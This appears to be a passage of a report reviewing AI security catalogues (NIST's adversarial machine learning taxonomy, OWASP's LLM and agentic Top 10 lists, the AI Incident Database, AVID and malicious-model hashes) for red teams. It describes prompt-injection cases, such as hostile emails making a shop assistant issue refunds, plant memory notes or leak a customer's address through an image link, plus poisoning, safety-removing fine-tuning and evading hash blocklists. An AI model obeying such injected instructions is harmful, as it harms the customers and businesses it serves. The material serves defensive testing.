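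For predictive systems, the list of capabilities also includes control of the inputs that a finished model receives, control of the source code, and "label limit", a restriction that prevents the attacker from choosing the labels on training data. For example, someone who wants to corrupt a malware detector can submit files to the service that collects its training data, but the service decides whether to label each file malicious. The attacker therefore has to corrupt the detector with correctly labelled files, which NIST calls clean-label poisoning. The attacker's capabilities also depend on the learning method. In federated learning, many participants train a model together and each sends in updates, so one dishonest participant can tamper with the model directly.

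The 2025 edition introduced an index that gives each attack an ID, such as NISTAML.015 for indirect prompt injection and NISTAML.018 for direct prompt injection. The index sorts attacks by goal, with an extra heading for supply-chain attacks. It lists an attack under each goal it serves, so its 36 lines contain only 23 different IDs. Direct prompt injection appears four times and indirect prompt injection three times.

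*Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, criticises NIST's arrangement because model poisoning has three IDs, depending on the system and the goal, and because "indirect prompt injection" and "misaligned outputs" describe the same attacks from different angles. The guide sorts attacks by technical method into eleven types, so that each attack has one place. This is better for counting attacks, but NIST's scheme is more useful for planning a test, since a tester who picks a heading must also decide what the attacker is after.

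### The new index of attacks on agents

The 2025 edition has little on agents. Vassilev and colleagues explain the basic danger in one paragraph. An agent passes the model's output to a tool and feeds the result back to the model, so hostile text in the result can hijack what the agent does next. The separate section on agents fills less than a page. No index entry is specific to agents, although "compromising connected resources", listed under privacy, comes close. In the slides, Vassilev says security research on agents is still at an early stage.

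In January 2026, NIST asked the public for more information about agent security. The request, in the Federal Register (2026), cites the 2025 taxonomy as a resource on attacks in general. It also cites research by CAISI, NIST's AI centre, whose staff had shown that agents could be hijacked.

NIST (2026) announced that the draft focuses on attacks on agentic systems and their mitigations, with an Agentic SI Attacks Taxonomy index alongside the general one. Both indexes are meant to let people refer to attacks precisely. The 2025 IDs are too coarse for this when the target is an agent. If one hostile email makes the shop's assistant pay a refund and another plants a false note in its memory for next week, both attacks are classified as NISTAML.015 with an integrity goal, though the shop would need different defences against them.

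NIST's announcement doesn't list the new index's entries, and they may still change in response to comments. Red teams writing reports before the final version should cite the 2025 ID and describe which tool or memory the attack reached.

### An attack enters because somebody has published it

The 2025 edition is based on a long literature review, conversations with experts and the authors' own research. NIST gives the same account of the draft, while Vassilev and colleagues, in the abstract of an earlier edition, described the taxonomy only as "built on" a survey of the literature. An expert could tell NIST about an unpublished attack, but the descriptions rely on citations of published work, so in practice an attack enters the taxonomy because somebody has published it.

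NIST gives too little detail for a reader to repeat its review. The closest thing to an inclusion rule is the phrase "the most widely studied and currently effective attacks" in the introduction to the 2025 edition, but the introduction doesn't define how many papers make an attack widely studied or how NIST judged which ones still work. It does count more than 11,354 references on adversarial machine learning posted from 2021 to July 2024 on arXiv, a site where researchers share papers. Vassilev's slides attribute that count to a search but don't give the search terms. Kiribuchi and colleagues count over 400 references in the edition itself, so even if all of them were among the arXiv references, NIST would be citing roughly 4% of that larger set. The announcement of the 2026 draft has no counts or selection rules.

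Nobody can calculate from the taxonomy how common each attack is in the research literature, because NIST picked its papers as examples to explain the attacks. In the generative half of the index, privacy has nine lines and availability has three. This shows how finely researchers have divided up privacy attacks, but it doesn't show that those attacks are three times as common, in papers or in practice.

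The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* counts it as a weakness that NIST's terminology isn't meant to be exhaustive. This seems a little unfair, because no readable document could cover a field that produces some 3,000 papers a year, and NIST is right to acknowledge this. The bigger problem is that NIST gives no rule for selecting attacks, so a reader can't tell whether it left one out because it was unimportant, obsolete or overlooked.

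Because the taxonomy relies on papers, it also favours attacks that are convenient to study. Images are convenient because researchers can change each pixel by a tiny amount and use the model's gradients to find the most damaging change. Researchers invented backdoor poisoning on images and have run many of the privacy attacks on image collections. An attack on a company's refund process is harder to publish because the researcher needs access to a company that has one.

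However, research papers can describe attacks years before they occur in the real world. Researchers demonstrated the first known poisoning attack in 2006, against software that generated signatures for computer worms. The first real-world case that Vassilev and colleagues give is from 2016, when Twitter users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay in under 24 hours. A red team that had dismissed poisoning before then because it appeared only in research would have overlooked a real risk.

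NIST also chose to limit the taxonomy to failures that involve an attacker, as STRIDE and ATLAS do. It leaves ordinary attacks on the computers and software around a model to ordinary security catalogues, so the taxonomy doesn't cover the one-click attack on OpenClaw. For a system like OpenClaw, a team also needs ATT&CK or ATLAS.

### Attacks missing from NIST or ATLAS

Kiribuchi and colleagues matched their own list of attacks to the IDs in ATLAS and the NIST taxonomy as of 2025. They found five attacks with no entry in ATLAS and two with no NIST ID.

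| Attack | What the attacker does | NIST, 2025 edition | ATLAS in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute inference | Works out a sensitive fact about a person in the training data | Under reconstruction | None |
| Property inference | Works out a fact about the training data as a whole, such as the share of patients with a disease | Own ID | None |
| Prompt stealing | Works out a prompt from the output it produced | Under data extraction | None |
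| Rowhammer | Disturbs memory chips through rapid, repeated access | Under model extraction | None |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | Trains a model further to remove its safety behaviour | No ID | None |
| Code injection | Hides a program in a model file, to run when somebody loads it | No ID | Two techniques |

Vassilev and colleagues cover adversarial fine-tuning under the name "fine-tuning circumvention", as something an attacker with control of the model can do, but they don't give it an ID. The guide's criticism of NIST on this point is therefore too harsh. The taxonomy omits code injection because a hidden program that runs when a file opens is an ordinary software attack, which is outside its scope. Vassilev does warn about it in his slides, where he lists such flaws in common formats for storing models.

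The gaps are consistent with how each catalogue's material is gathered. A body of papers covers property inference against several kinds of model, and a victim would find the attack hard to notice. Security companies look for and demonstrate code injection, as HiddenLayer did with the ransomware in an image-recognition model. Still, MITRE's evidence rules don't explain the missing entries, because MITRE accepts laboratory results for ATLAS, and Standard Chartered had raised adversarial fine-tuning with MITRE in 2024.

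The agent techniques that MITRE added in September 2025 fill none of the five gaps. ATLAS has since grown by about half, so the guide's table doesn't reliably show what ATLAS lacks today. A team that cares about one of these attacks should search the current ATLAS.yaml for it under several names. The comparison is more useful as a reason to consult both catalogues. A hospital that trains a model on patient records would have found property inference in NIST's taxonomy but not in the 2025 version of ATLAS.

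### What a red team can and can't take from it

Suppose one red team reports that 2% of its hostile emails got through, and another team, testing a different assistant, reports 40%. If the first team had no inside knowledge, while the second had its assistant's hidden instructions and the names of its tools, the two figures are a poor basis for comparing the assistants. Using NIST's axes, each team would report its result together with the goal, what the tester controlled and what the tester knew.

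Access to a model also varies. Vassilev and colleagues note that some services let a user adjust how the model picks its words, or see each word's probability, while others return only finished text. A useful test record for the shop might list indirect prompt injection (NISTAML.015), an integrity goal, control of one email per attempt, black-box access, and no view of the assistant's reply. The team would have to add the number of attempts and the model version, which aren't among the taxonomy's axes.

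The knowledge axis also helps testers choose how hard to test. Black-box attacks are the most practical for real attackers because they need only the access that ordinary users have. White-box tests show what the worst possible attacker could do, and NIST includes attacks by someone who knows which defences are in place. Vassilev and colleagues have good reason to insist on such attacks, because researchers have often published defences that were tested against weak attacks and later broken. Vassilev and colleagues cite one group that got past 13 published defences by designing attacks to suit them. If the shop buys a filter for hostile emails, at least one of its testers should know how the filter works.

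The taxonomy is much less help in deciding which attacks to try first. Many of its numbers measure how much effort an attack takes. Recent black-box evasion attacks, for example, typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. According to Vassilev's slides, poisoning can succeed with about 0.001% of the training data, or 10,000 documents in a collection of a billion. These figures show that the attacks are practical, which is a good reason to take them seriously, but not that anyone is carrying them out. NIST doesn't seem to be looking for that information either. The slides list new attacks, mitigations, technology trends and terminology as the contributions it wants, but not evidence of how often attacks occur.

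In the 2025 edition, only the parts on evasion and poisoning have a section about real-world attacks. In the poisoning section, Vassilev and colleagues write that these attacks are difficult to mount outside the laboratory because the attacker needs some control over training. Besides Tay, they mention campaigns in which attackers sent millions of emails to corrupt Gmail's spam filter, and a case where someone submitted altered ransomware samples to VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware. They took the VirusTotal case from ATLAS, along with several demonstrations of evasion. A threat that appears in both the NIST taxonomy and ATLAS may therefore rest on a single report, so a team shouldn't count it as confirmed twice.

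For evasion, NIST cites figures from ID.me, a company that checks people's identity for US state agencies. ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks in the second half of 2020, by people using masks, deepfakes and pictures of others. This is good evidence that such fraud happens, but it doesn't show how common it is, because NIST doesn't say how many checks ID.me ran in that period.

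Apruzzese and colleagues, whom the taxonomy cites, examined 4,600 samples that the image classifier in a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain. They identified 100 of these, or about 2%, as adversarial, a figure that doesn't apply to phishing pages in general. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, and none had used the optimisation techniques that take up several pages of the taxonomy. A team testing a similar detector should therefore try simple image edits before gradient-based attacks.

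## The OWASP Top 10 lists, risks ranked by practitioners

OWASP (the Open Worldwide Application Security Project), a non-profit that publishes free security guidance, ranks risks, whereas ATLAS and the NIST taxonomy sort attacks without ranking them. Its best-known publication is a Top 10 for web applications, and its GenAI Security Project now maintains two similar lists, one for applications built on large language models and one for AI agents. The lists have no legal force, but Respan (2026), a company that sells red-teaming software, reports that auditors and corporate buyers treat them as a baseline. OWASP still orders the language-model list largely by practitioners' votes, although it now also uses a count of recorded incidents.

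### The two current lists

OWASP (2026) published the latest list for language-model applications on 3 August 2026. The table traces its ten entries back through the 2025 edition, published in November 2024, and the 2023 edition. Some entries had different names in the earlier editions.

| Entry in 2026 | What goes wrong | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Injection | Input changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer didn't intend | 1 | 1 | 1 |
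| Sensitive Information Disclosure | Confidential data gets out through a channel nobody authorized | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Excessive Agency | The model has more tools, permissions or freedom than its job needs, so a bad output does damage | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Supply Chain | A model, dataset or platform from outside isn't what it claims to be | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Data and Model Poisoning | Somebody corrupts the data or the model | 3 | 4 | 5 |
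| Unbounded Consumption | Uncontrolled use runs up costs or stops the service | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| Misinformation | A person or program acts on a wrong but credible answer | 9 | 9 | 7 |
| Hidden Context Exposure | A user extracts instructions or other material that the application hides | – | 7 | 8 |
| Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | Somebody exploits the similarity search that chooses documents for the model | – | 8 | 9 |
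| Improper Output Handling | Another program uses the model's output without checking it | 2 | 5 | 10 |

Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* notes that OWASP kept all ten categories from 2025 but changed the rank of eight. The ID numbers follow the ranks, so LLM06, which was Excessive Agency in 2025, is now Unbounded Consumption. A red team that files a finding under "LLM06" should add the year.

This list includes misinformation, which can occur without an attacker. It therefore covers the shop assistant's invented returns policy, which STRIDE, ATLAS and the NIST taxonomy leave out.

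OWASP (2025) released a separate list for agents on 10 December 2025, after more than a year of research and review with over 100 contributors. Its ten entries, ASI01 to ASI10, include goal hijacking, memory poisoning and rogue agents. OWASP's language-model list covers a model that is one component of an application, while the agentic list covers a model that acts, with tools to call and memory that lasts between sessions. The shop's assistant drafts replies for staff but can also issue refunds, so its testers need both lists.

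In OWASP's release, John Sotiropoulos, one of the agentic list's leaders, describes its guidance as "grounded in real-world attacks and mitigations". Real attacks can justify including a risk without determining its rank. Expert review and a set of real cases are no reason to think that ASI01 happens more often than ASI02.

### How risks get onto the list and into order

For the 2025 edition, OWASP's volunteers gathered proposals in brainstorming sessions, put them to a vote and refined the entries with feedback from professionals, according to OWASP's announcement. They also surveyed practitioners in 2024, asking for opinions on the existing list and a ranking of areas to explore. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, said at the time that he wanted to hear about risks "that may not be showing up in our data", Malware News reported.

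The volunteers also decide how broad each category is. After 2023 they folded Model Theft into Unbounded Consumption and divided Insecure Plugin Design between Excessive Agency and Supply Chain. In 2026 they put attacks hidden in images or sound under Prompt Injection, and insecure code written by AI assistants under Improper Output Handling. According to Respan, they did so because narrow new categories would have fragmented the list for no benefit. This is sensible, but it affects the ranking, because a broad category can attract more votes and incidents than a narrow one even if the underlying risks haven't changed.

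The 2026 edition is the first in which incidents influenced the order. The project collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, Wilson told the security company ReversingLabs. It then built classifiers to read them, and 6,639 records, or 86%, had enough detail to sort. OWASP gave the vote three-quarters of the weight and the incident record one quarter:

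score = ¾ × vote + ¼ × incidents.

The vote and the incident record disagreed sharply on some risks. Prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten if OWASP had ranked by incidents alone. Misinformation ranked near the bottom of the vote but near the top of the incident record.

The ranking depends on exactly what OWASP put into the formula. Suppose it had averaged each risk's two positions, with the vote weighted at 75% and the record at 25%. If Misinformation was ninth in the vote and second in the record, it would score 7.25, close to its final seventh place. Prompt injection was first in the vote and at best eleventh in the record, so it would score at least 3.5. But Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an article by a security vendor, reports that the vote and the data fully agreed on Sensitive Information Disclosure. If that risk was second in both, it would score 2 and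 replace prompt injection in first place.

Prompt injection stayed first, so OWASP probably combined scores that reflect how far apart the risks were. If both inputs were on the same scale, its lead in the vote had to be more than a third of its shortfall in the incident record, so voters would have had to put it well ahead. The maintainers may instead have adjusted the order by hand, although ReversingLabs reports that the weighting determined every final rank.

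### The web list and its incidence rate

OWASP's older Top 10 for web applications draws on results from firms that test other people's software, though OWASP surveys practitioners for that list too. Respan puts the contributed data behind the 2025 web edition at more than 2.8 million applications. From such results OWASP can work out an incidence rate, which is the share of tested applications that have a given weakness:

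incidence rate = applications with the weakness ÷ applications tested for it.

Suppose one firm tests 600 websites and finds that 30 let users open other people's records, and another tests 400 and finds 10. The incidence rate is 40 ÷ 1,000, or 4%. Each site counts once no matter how many such faults it has, so a tool that reports every fault separately can't inflate the figure.

The rate covers only applications that somebody chose to test, and it measures how common a weakness is rather than how often attackers use it. But it has a denominator that readers can interpret. The incident records behind the language-model list don't include a count of exposed applications, so they can show only how often a risk was recorded.

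Many of the records may not describe attacks. OWASP (2026), in its September announcement, calls them "real-world AI security incidents", but an entry in a vulnerability database normally describes a flaw found in a product, whether or not anyone exploited it. The harm database adds a different kind of event, such as an assistant inventing a returns policy. Vulnerability databases don't usually list such events, so much of Misinformation's high position probably comes from the harm reports. If OWASP had used twice as many harm reports, Misinformation would have looked even more common.

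Testing firms could in principle pool their results on language-model applications and calculate an incidence rate for prompt injection. It would be harder to interpret than the web figure, because an attack that fails once against an assistant may succeed later. A firm that sends ten hostile emails and one that sends a thousand would report very different rates for the same assistants, so firms would need to agree on a standard number of attempts.

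### Prompt injection, first in every edition

Prompt injection has ranked first since 2023, but its definition has widened. The 2026 definition covers input from legitimate users as well as attackers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Respan adds that the input need not be readable by a human or visible on screen. It can arrive in a retrieved document, a tool's output, an image or the model's stored memory. This is broader than the usual sense, in which somebody plants instructions for the model to follow, so OWASP's count isn't comparable with one from a catalogue that uses the narrower meaning.

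The 2026 entry also puts more emphasis on attacks that persist in an assistant's memory or make it misuse its tools. Both are good reasons to take the risk more seriously than in 2023, but neither is about how many attacks occur.

OWASP's maintainers attribute the low count to what they call a "defense effect". They say teams work so hard against prompt injection that fewer clean exploits reach a public database, so the count understates the danger. This could well be true, because effective protection can make successful attacks rare even when the threat is serious.

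But the count could also be low because few attackers tried, victims didn't notice, or vendors treated successful injections as quirks of the model that needed no public entry. The records could also have gone into another category. OWASP defines Excessive Agency to include damaging actions regardless of what made the model misbehave. If a hostile email gets the shop's assistant to pay a refund, a classifier that can choose only one label might reasonably file the case under Excessive Agency instead of Prompt Injection.

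Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers improve their injection techniques faster than models learn to detect them, which also fits poorly with the idea that defences keep the prompt injection count down. Defences outside the model, such as human approval of payments, might still be working, but OWASP can't tell from a database of published flaws, which doesn't record how many injections people attempted or where each one stopped. The maintainers also explain away the surprisingly low count for prompt injection while more or less accepting the surprisingly high count for misinformation.

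### The case for letting experts decide

The maintainers have a reasonable argument for relying on votes. Wilson says the risks were purely theoretical when they drew up the first list, so there was no incident record to rank. The 2026 edition was the first for which he thought there was enough data. The project's leaders regard the list as a consensus product and didn't want one noisy year of incidents to override hundreds of practitioners. The incident data gets a quarter of the weight, which is enough to move an entry by a tier when the data and the votes are far apart, but not enough to rewrite the list. Practitioners may also know about attacks that companies keep quiet, which many companies do, and about products too new to have a record.

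All of this supports asking experts what to worry about, but it gives much less support to reading their answers as estimates of frequency. Misinformation is the clearest reason for caution, because the vote and the incident record differed most there. The record is imperfect too, but at least one of the two must be a poor guide to how often that failure happens. Advait Patel, an engineer who created a tool for OWASP, told ReversingLabs that the vote reflects what practitioners are worried about and working on, while the incident data reflects harm that has occurred. He is probably right, and if so, averaging the two gives a number that is hard to interpret.

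Three first places in a row aren't independent confirmations, because people who voted in 2026 had probably read the 2025 list, and many will have trained colleagues or bought tools because of it. Palo Alto Networks and PromptArmor, which both say in OWASP's announcement that they took part in the work, also sell AI security products. That doesn't show that they voted in their own interest, and people who defend systems for a living are the obvious ones to ask. But voters with the same reading, training and customers can make the same mistakes. A larger vote would reduce random error but wouldn't correct those shared mistakes.

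### Reading a rank as a red team

A rank combines several judgements into one number. Suppose one threat costs a company £50 each time and occurs 100 times a year, while another costs £50,000 and occurs once in ten years. Each costs £5,000 a year on average. A voter who thinks about frequency will rank the first threat higher, while one who thinks about severity will rank the second higher. Readers can't tell from the final list which consideration decided the order.

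The experts whom ReversingLabs interviewed, for example, give different reasons why prompt injection ranks first. Jason Soroko of Sectigo, a security company, says the flaw is hard to fix because it is architectural, so mitigations can lower its probability but never to zero. Pete Pickerill, who co-founded the software company Liquibase, stresses its severity, since a manipulated agent can do real harm where a manipulated chatbot would only embarrass its owner.

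Changes in rank between editions are just as easy to misread. Improper Output Handling fell from fifth to tenth while OWASP widened its scope, and Patel attributes the fall to other risks becoming more urgent. Since there are only ten places, every entry that rises pushes another one down. Mend.io's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* reads too much into Misinformation's position when it infers that the most expensive failures have no attacker, because OWASP counted incidents, and a count doesn't show what each one cost.

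A red team can still use the list to check its coverage. Respan suggests naming the product feature that makes each category reachable, and labelling any category that nobody tested as untested rather than passed. Some categories take more access to test than others. The shop's testers can try prompt injection by sending emails, but they have to see where the model and its data came from to test for poisoning or supply-chain problems.

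They should also be willing to start from the bottom of the list. Suppose staff read the assistant's drafts in a browser that loads images automatically. A hostile email could tell the assistant to include an image whose web address contains another customer's home address. When an employee opens the draft, the browser requests the image and sends that home address to the attacker's server. OWASP covers this under Improper Output Handling, which it ranks tenth, but for this shop it may deserve a test before most of the nine above it.

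OWASP's main advice in 2026 is to assume that somebody will fool the model and to build the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when that happens. Once one hostile email has fooled a customer-service assistant, for example, testers can stop looking for other phrasings and treat the assistant as under an attacker's control. They can then find out how many customer records it can read, how large a refund it can issue and how long it takes anyone to notice.

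## Databases of AI incidents, flaws and malicious files

The incident count that OWASP used in its ranking came from public databases, which red teams can also search. Some databases record harm involving AI systems, and others record flaws in models and software. Security companies also publish short lists of malicious files. In March 2026, Krawczyk and colleagues at the telecoms company Orange in Poland reviewed all of these as possible sources of threat intelligence about AI. The AI Incident Database is the largest collection of real events they describe, but most of its entries aren't attacks on AI systems, and many have no label for their cause.

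### Reports and incidents

In the AI Incident Database, an incident is an event, and a report is a source document about it, such as a news article or a court filing. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to attach later articles, lawsuits and regulators' notices about an event to the existing incident. The 5,499 reports counted in March 2026 therefore cover only 1,366 events. By the end of July, the numbering had reached Incident 1618.

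Before adding an incident to the database, editors check that there was a specific event, that an AI system helped to cause it, and that somebody suffered harm or nearly did. For a near harm, something outside the system must have prevented the damage. For example, the event counts if a robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects the problem and shuts itself down.

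This rule excludes many failed attacks. If a hostile email persuades the shop's assistant to start a large refund, the event could qualify even if a bank employee stops the payment, but it normally wouldn't if the shop's own filter blocks the email. Editors also leave out most proof-of-concept demonstrations, so the one-click attack on OpenClaw, a case study in ATLAS, wouldn't ordinarily count as an incident. They can file an unexploited flaw as an "issue" instead.

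### Who finds the incidents

Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, but its lead editor, Daniel Atherton, has contributed more than half of the collection. The database's *About* page credits him with 902 new incidents, anonymous contributors with 156, and Khoa Lam, the next named person, with 93. The contents therefore depend heavily on where Atherton looks.

Atherton's searches can change the totals quickly. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) covers the 148 incidents added from May to July 2026. Reports of manipulated videos around Kosovo's election had led him to search back through the local press, and at least 13 of the 148 titles mention Kosovo. In the previous quarter, he had run similar searches of news and fact-checking sites across the Balkans. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs. Dates can also mislead, because an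 incident can be added years after its listed date. One of the 148 is dated January 2020.

This kind of searching improves the archive by adding events that the English-language press missed, but it also makes trends hard to interpret. If Atherton spent a month looking for prompt injections, the database would probably show a rise in them.

### Labels for harm and for cause

Nearly every incident has the basic fields, but counting causes requires the optional labels. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, designed a labelling scheme for harm. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* page explains that an incident meets the scheme's definition only if an entity experienced harm or the risk of it, and that harm is directly linked to the behaviour of an AI system. This definition is stricter than the database's own. In information and communication, the sector with the most labelled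 incidents, 59 of 82 met CSET's definition.

Two CSET annotators classified each incident independently, and others reviewed their work. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) counted 214 incidents classified this way.

The other main scheme, GMF (Goals, Methods and Failures), covers technical causes. According to the AI Incident Database's *GMF* page, annotators record what the system was for (such as face recognition), how it worked (such as a transformer, the design behind most language models) and why it failed. One possible reason is concept drift, in which the world changes after training and makes the model's answers outdated. News stories rarely include this much detail, so annotators mark each label as "known" or "potential" and attach the passage that supports it.

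The goals in GMF are those of the AI system, although Krawczyk and colleagues at one point describe GMF as recording what the adversary intended, which would make it ideal for counting attacks. The most frequent known failures are "generalization failure", with 68 incidents, and "unsafe exposure or access", with 47, and neither label shows whether there was an attacker.

Dividing these counts by the number of incidents doesn't give a reliable percentage for the whole database either. Suppose annotators have labelled 300 of 1,600 incidents and found a certain cause in 60 of those 300 (20%). The cause's true share of the database could be anywhere from about 4% (60 ÷ 1,600), if none of the other 1,300 incidents has it, to 85% (1,360 ÷ 1,600), if all of them do.

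The labelled incidents don't look like a random sample of the current database, so the 20% may not be a fair estimate. The most common known goal in GMF is autonomous driving, with 37 incidents, while the largest group in Atherton's summer roundup was scams and impersonation. Researchers who need to know the causes of incidents therefore often do their own labelling. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), for example, extracted 1,130 incidents and matched them to a list of vulnerabilities.

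### How many incidents are attacks on AI systems

Software can label incidents much faster than people can. The AI Incident Database's *MIT* page shows labels that software assigned to 988 incidents, based on a list of AI risks from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

| Label | Incidents | Share of the 988 |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional | 416 | 42% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 283 | 29% |
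| Privacy and security | 76 | 8% |

The first two figures are far too high because they include cases where people used AI to attack somebody else, for instance with a cloned voice. Attacks on AI systems have their own subcategory within "privacy and security", alongside accidental leaks of personal data. About 8% is therefore a rough upper limit, though the true share could be higher if the software filed some attacks elsewhere, such as under fraud when the attacker stole money.

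The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* now covers 1,600 incidents, sorted by a language model. The Initiative has spot-checked the labels but hasn't finished a systematic validation, and it advises treating patterns as indicative. Its *AI Incident Tracker* classes 51% of incidents as intentionally caused, but the systems involved were most often built to generate deepfake video. The Initiative also reports that most incidents with malicious actors in the past three years were frauds, scams or targeted attacks on people.

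Titles offer a rough check on the 8%. Of the 122 incidents numbered 1471 to 1592 in Atherton's summer roundup, three clearly describe an attack on an AI system:

- A petition to a Brazilian labour court contained a hidden prompt injection meant to manipulate an AI system called Galileu.
- Meta's AI support bot reportedly enabled people to take over well-known Instagram accounts.
- An X user reportedly wrote a prompt in Morse code that got a trading bot linked to the chatbot Grok to transfer $200,000 in tokens.

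That is about 2.5%. A fourth incident, in which fraudsters in India used deepfakes to change the phone number on a businessman's identity record, would also count if the deepfakes had to fool a face-recognition system. The real share of recorded incidents is probably a few percent, and almost certainly below 10%. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) also suggests a low share, since unreliable outputs and bias were the most common failures among the 133 incidents it classified.

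This is a recorded prevalence, so the shop can't use it to estimate how likely an attack on its assistant is. Atherton and McGregor warn against turning incident counts into safety rates without knowing how many systems were exposed.

### AVID and CVE

The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) collects flaws rather than harmful events. The AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, a volunteer-supported group, runs it, and contributors submit the entries. Each vulnerability can have several reports attached, each describing an example of the flaw, whereas a report in the AI Incident Database is a source about an event.

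AVID classifies risks in two ways. Its effect view, meant mainly for auditors, divides them into security, ethics and performance, so it includes biased or inaccurate models as well as attacks. Its life-cycle view helps developers see the stage at which a risk arises. The six stages run from understanding the business problem, through gathering and preparing data, to building, evaluating and deploying the model. Poisoned training data would come under security in the effect view and under one of the data stages in the life-cycle view.

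Krawczyk and colleagues found 40 vulnerabilities on the website, 13 from 2022 and 27 from 2023, but only ten reports. If each report belongs to one vulnerability, at least 30 vulnerabilities have no visible report. Two of the reports date from 2025, so the project is still active, but the collection is too small for useful percentages, since one contributor could double the number of reports by adding ten.

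One of the 2025 reports concerns a model that judges whether a sentence is positive or negative. In 2022, a user showed that its score for the neutral sentence "This film was filmed in [country]" depended on the country. AVID files this under ethics and the deployment stage. Krawczyk and colleagues reprint the entry but also write that AVID doesn't currently cover deployment, which seems to be a mistake.

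CVE is a much more established register that gives each software flaw an identifier vendors, customers and scanning tools can use. It covers AI products well when the problem is in ordinary code, as in the one-click attack on OpenClaw. OWASP also found many of its records in public vulnerability databases, which suggests that plenty of flaws in AI products already have entries.

Flaws in a model's behaviour fit the register less well. If the shop's assistant obeys one hostile email in 50, nobody can point to a faulty line of code, and the next version of the model might obey one in 80. People must also agree that something is a flaw, and they disagreed about Ray's missing authorization check. *Mind the Gap* (2024) argues that established ways of disclosing vulnerabilities and AI security practice are growing apart.

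Krawczyk and colleagues conclude that AI has no widely accepted counterpart to CVE, to CWE (a list of types of software weakness) or to CVSS (a scale of severity). They describe a proposal by Pispa and Halunen to record when in a system's life a flaw arises, which qualities it damages, and how severe the result is on a seven-level scale that ends with the attacker in full control. Krawczyk and colleagues don't estimate how many AI flaws have CVE identifiers. On this evidence, the CVE register covers the software around models reasonably well but the models themselves only in part.

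### Hashes of malicious model files

Krawczyk and colleagues reprint only four hashes of malicious model files from Hugging Face, two for each of two models that ReversingLabs investigated. A company can hash every model file it downloads and compare the results with the list. The check is quick, requires no understanding of the model, and very rarely raises false alarms.

Hash functions are designed so that any change to a file produces a very different hash. The SHA-1 hash of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" begins 2fd4e1c6, but if "cog" replaces "dog", it begins de9f2c7f. An attacker can therefore change one unimportant number among a model's billions of weights, or rename a variable in a program hidden in the file, and the file will do the same damage but no longer match the list of known malicious files.

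Network addresses also become outdated. Krawczyk and colleagues reprint four addresses that another security company, NSFOCUS, linked to malicious models. The last recorded attack from one of them was in 2019. Blocking that address might stop no attacks, or might block whoever uses it now.

Similarity hashes are meant to change only a little when a file changes a little. Krawczyk and colleagues suggest borrowing two from malware analysis, TLSH and LZJD. LZJD breaks each file into a set of short byte sequences, much as a compression program does, and estimates how far two sets overlap:

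J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| ÷ |A ∪ B|.

If two files have 1,000 sequences each and share 950, there are 1,050 different sequences in all, and the similarity is 950 ÷ 1,050, or about 0.9. An exact hash would only show that the files differ.

Deep hashing uses a neural network to turn features of a model, such as its weights and structure, into a string of ones and zeros. Similar models should get similar strings. A program compares two strings by counting the positions where they differ, so 10110010 and 10110110 are at distance 1. The method could in principle catch a malicious model that its author has saved in another format.

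All of these methods need a similarity threshold, which is harder to set for models. Suppose an attacker adds a 10-kilobyte program to a popular 5-gigabyte model. The program makes up 0.0002% of the file, so a whole-file comparison would either miss the malicious copy or flag the original too. Hashing any embedded program separately from the weights should work better. Krawczyk and colleagues sensibly propose combining exact lookups with similarity searches, but they don't test the methods on malicious models. They leave the design of new indicators, such as signs of tampering in a model's weights, to future work.

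### How reliable the review finds its sources

Krawczyk and colleagues rate ATLAS and the AI Incident Database as the most mature and reliable sources. They think AVID is promising but needs more contributors. They consider the lists of malicious models reliable for some cases but very limited in coverage. They find that prompt-injection datasets vary in quality. Overall, they call the sources an incomplete foundation.

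This ranking is plausible, but it rests on the reviewers' judgement, since they didn't score the sources or check a sample of entries. The best source also depends on what a reader wants to know. The AI Incident Database is useful for finding out what people have alleged about an event, and its editors say they don't independently establish every claim. It is unreliable for estimating what share of failures has a given cause.

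The review has some errors of its own, including the ones about GMF and AVID. It also repeats another paper's count of 500 attacks, which it attributes to a MITRE ATLAS dataset. ATLAS had only 57 case studies in August 2026, so the 500 can't be ATLAS case studies. It is safer to check the review's numbers against their original sources before citing them.

### Which records a red team can test directly

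A record is ready to use in a test if it includes an input, a target and a way to recognise failure. The smallest collections are often the easiest to use by that standard.

| Record | Ready for a test? | What remains to be done |
|---|---|---|
| AVID report with an example input | Yes, on the same model | Decide how large a difference counts as a failure |
| CVE entry | Often | Check whether the affected version is installed, and find or write an exploit |
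| Hash of a malicious file | Yes, for testing a scanner | Make a harmless file to stand in for the real one |
| Labelled prompt-injection dataset | Yes | Choose prompts that suit the assistant |
| AI Incident Database entry | No | Have an analyst work out the method from the reports |

The AVID report on the film sentence is almost a complete test, since a tester can put in 50 country names and compare the scores. Such entries are rare, though, and Howard (2025) notes in *InjectLab* that AVID does not organise the flaws it lists by attacker technique or supply ready-made simulations.

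To test a file scanner, the team can put the hash of a harmless file on the scanner's blocklist and confirm that the scanner stops it. The team then changes one byte and tries again. If the altered file gets through, the scanner relies on exact hashes.

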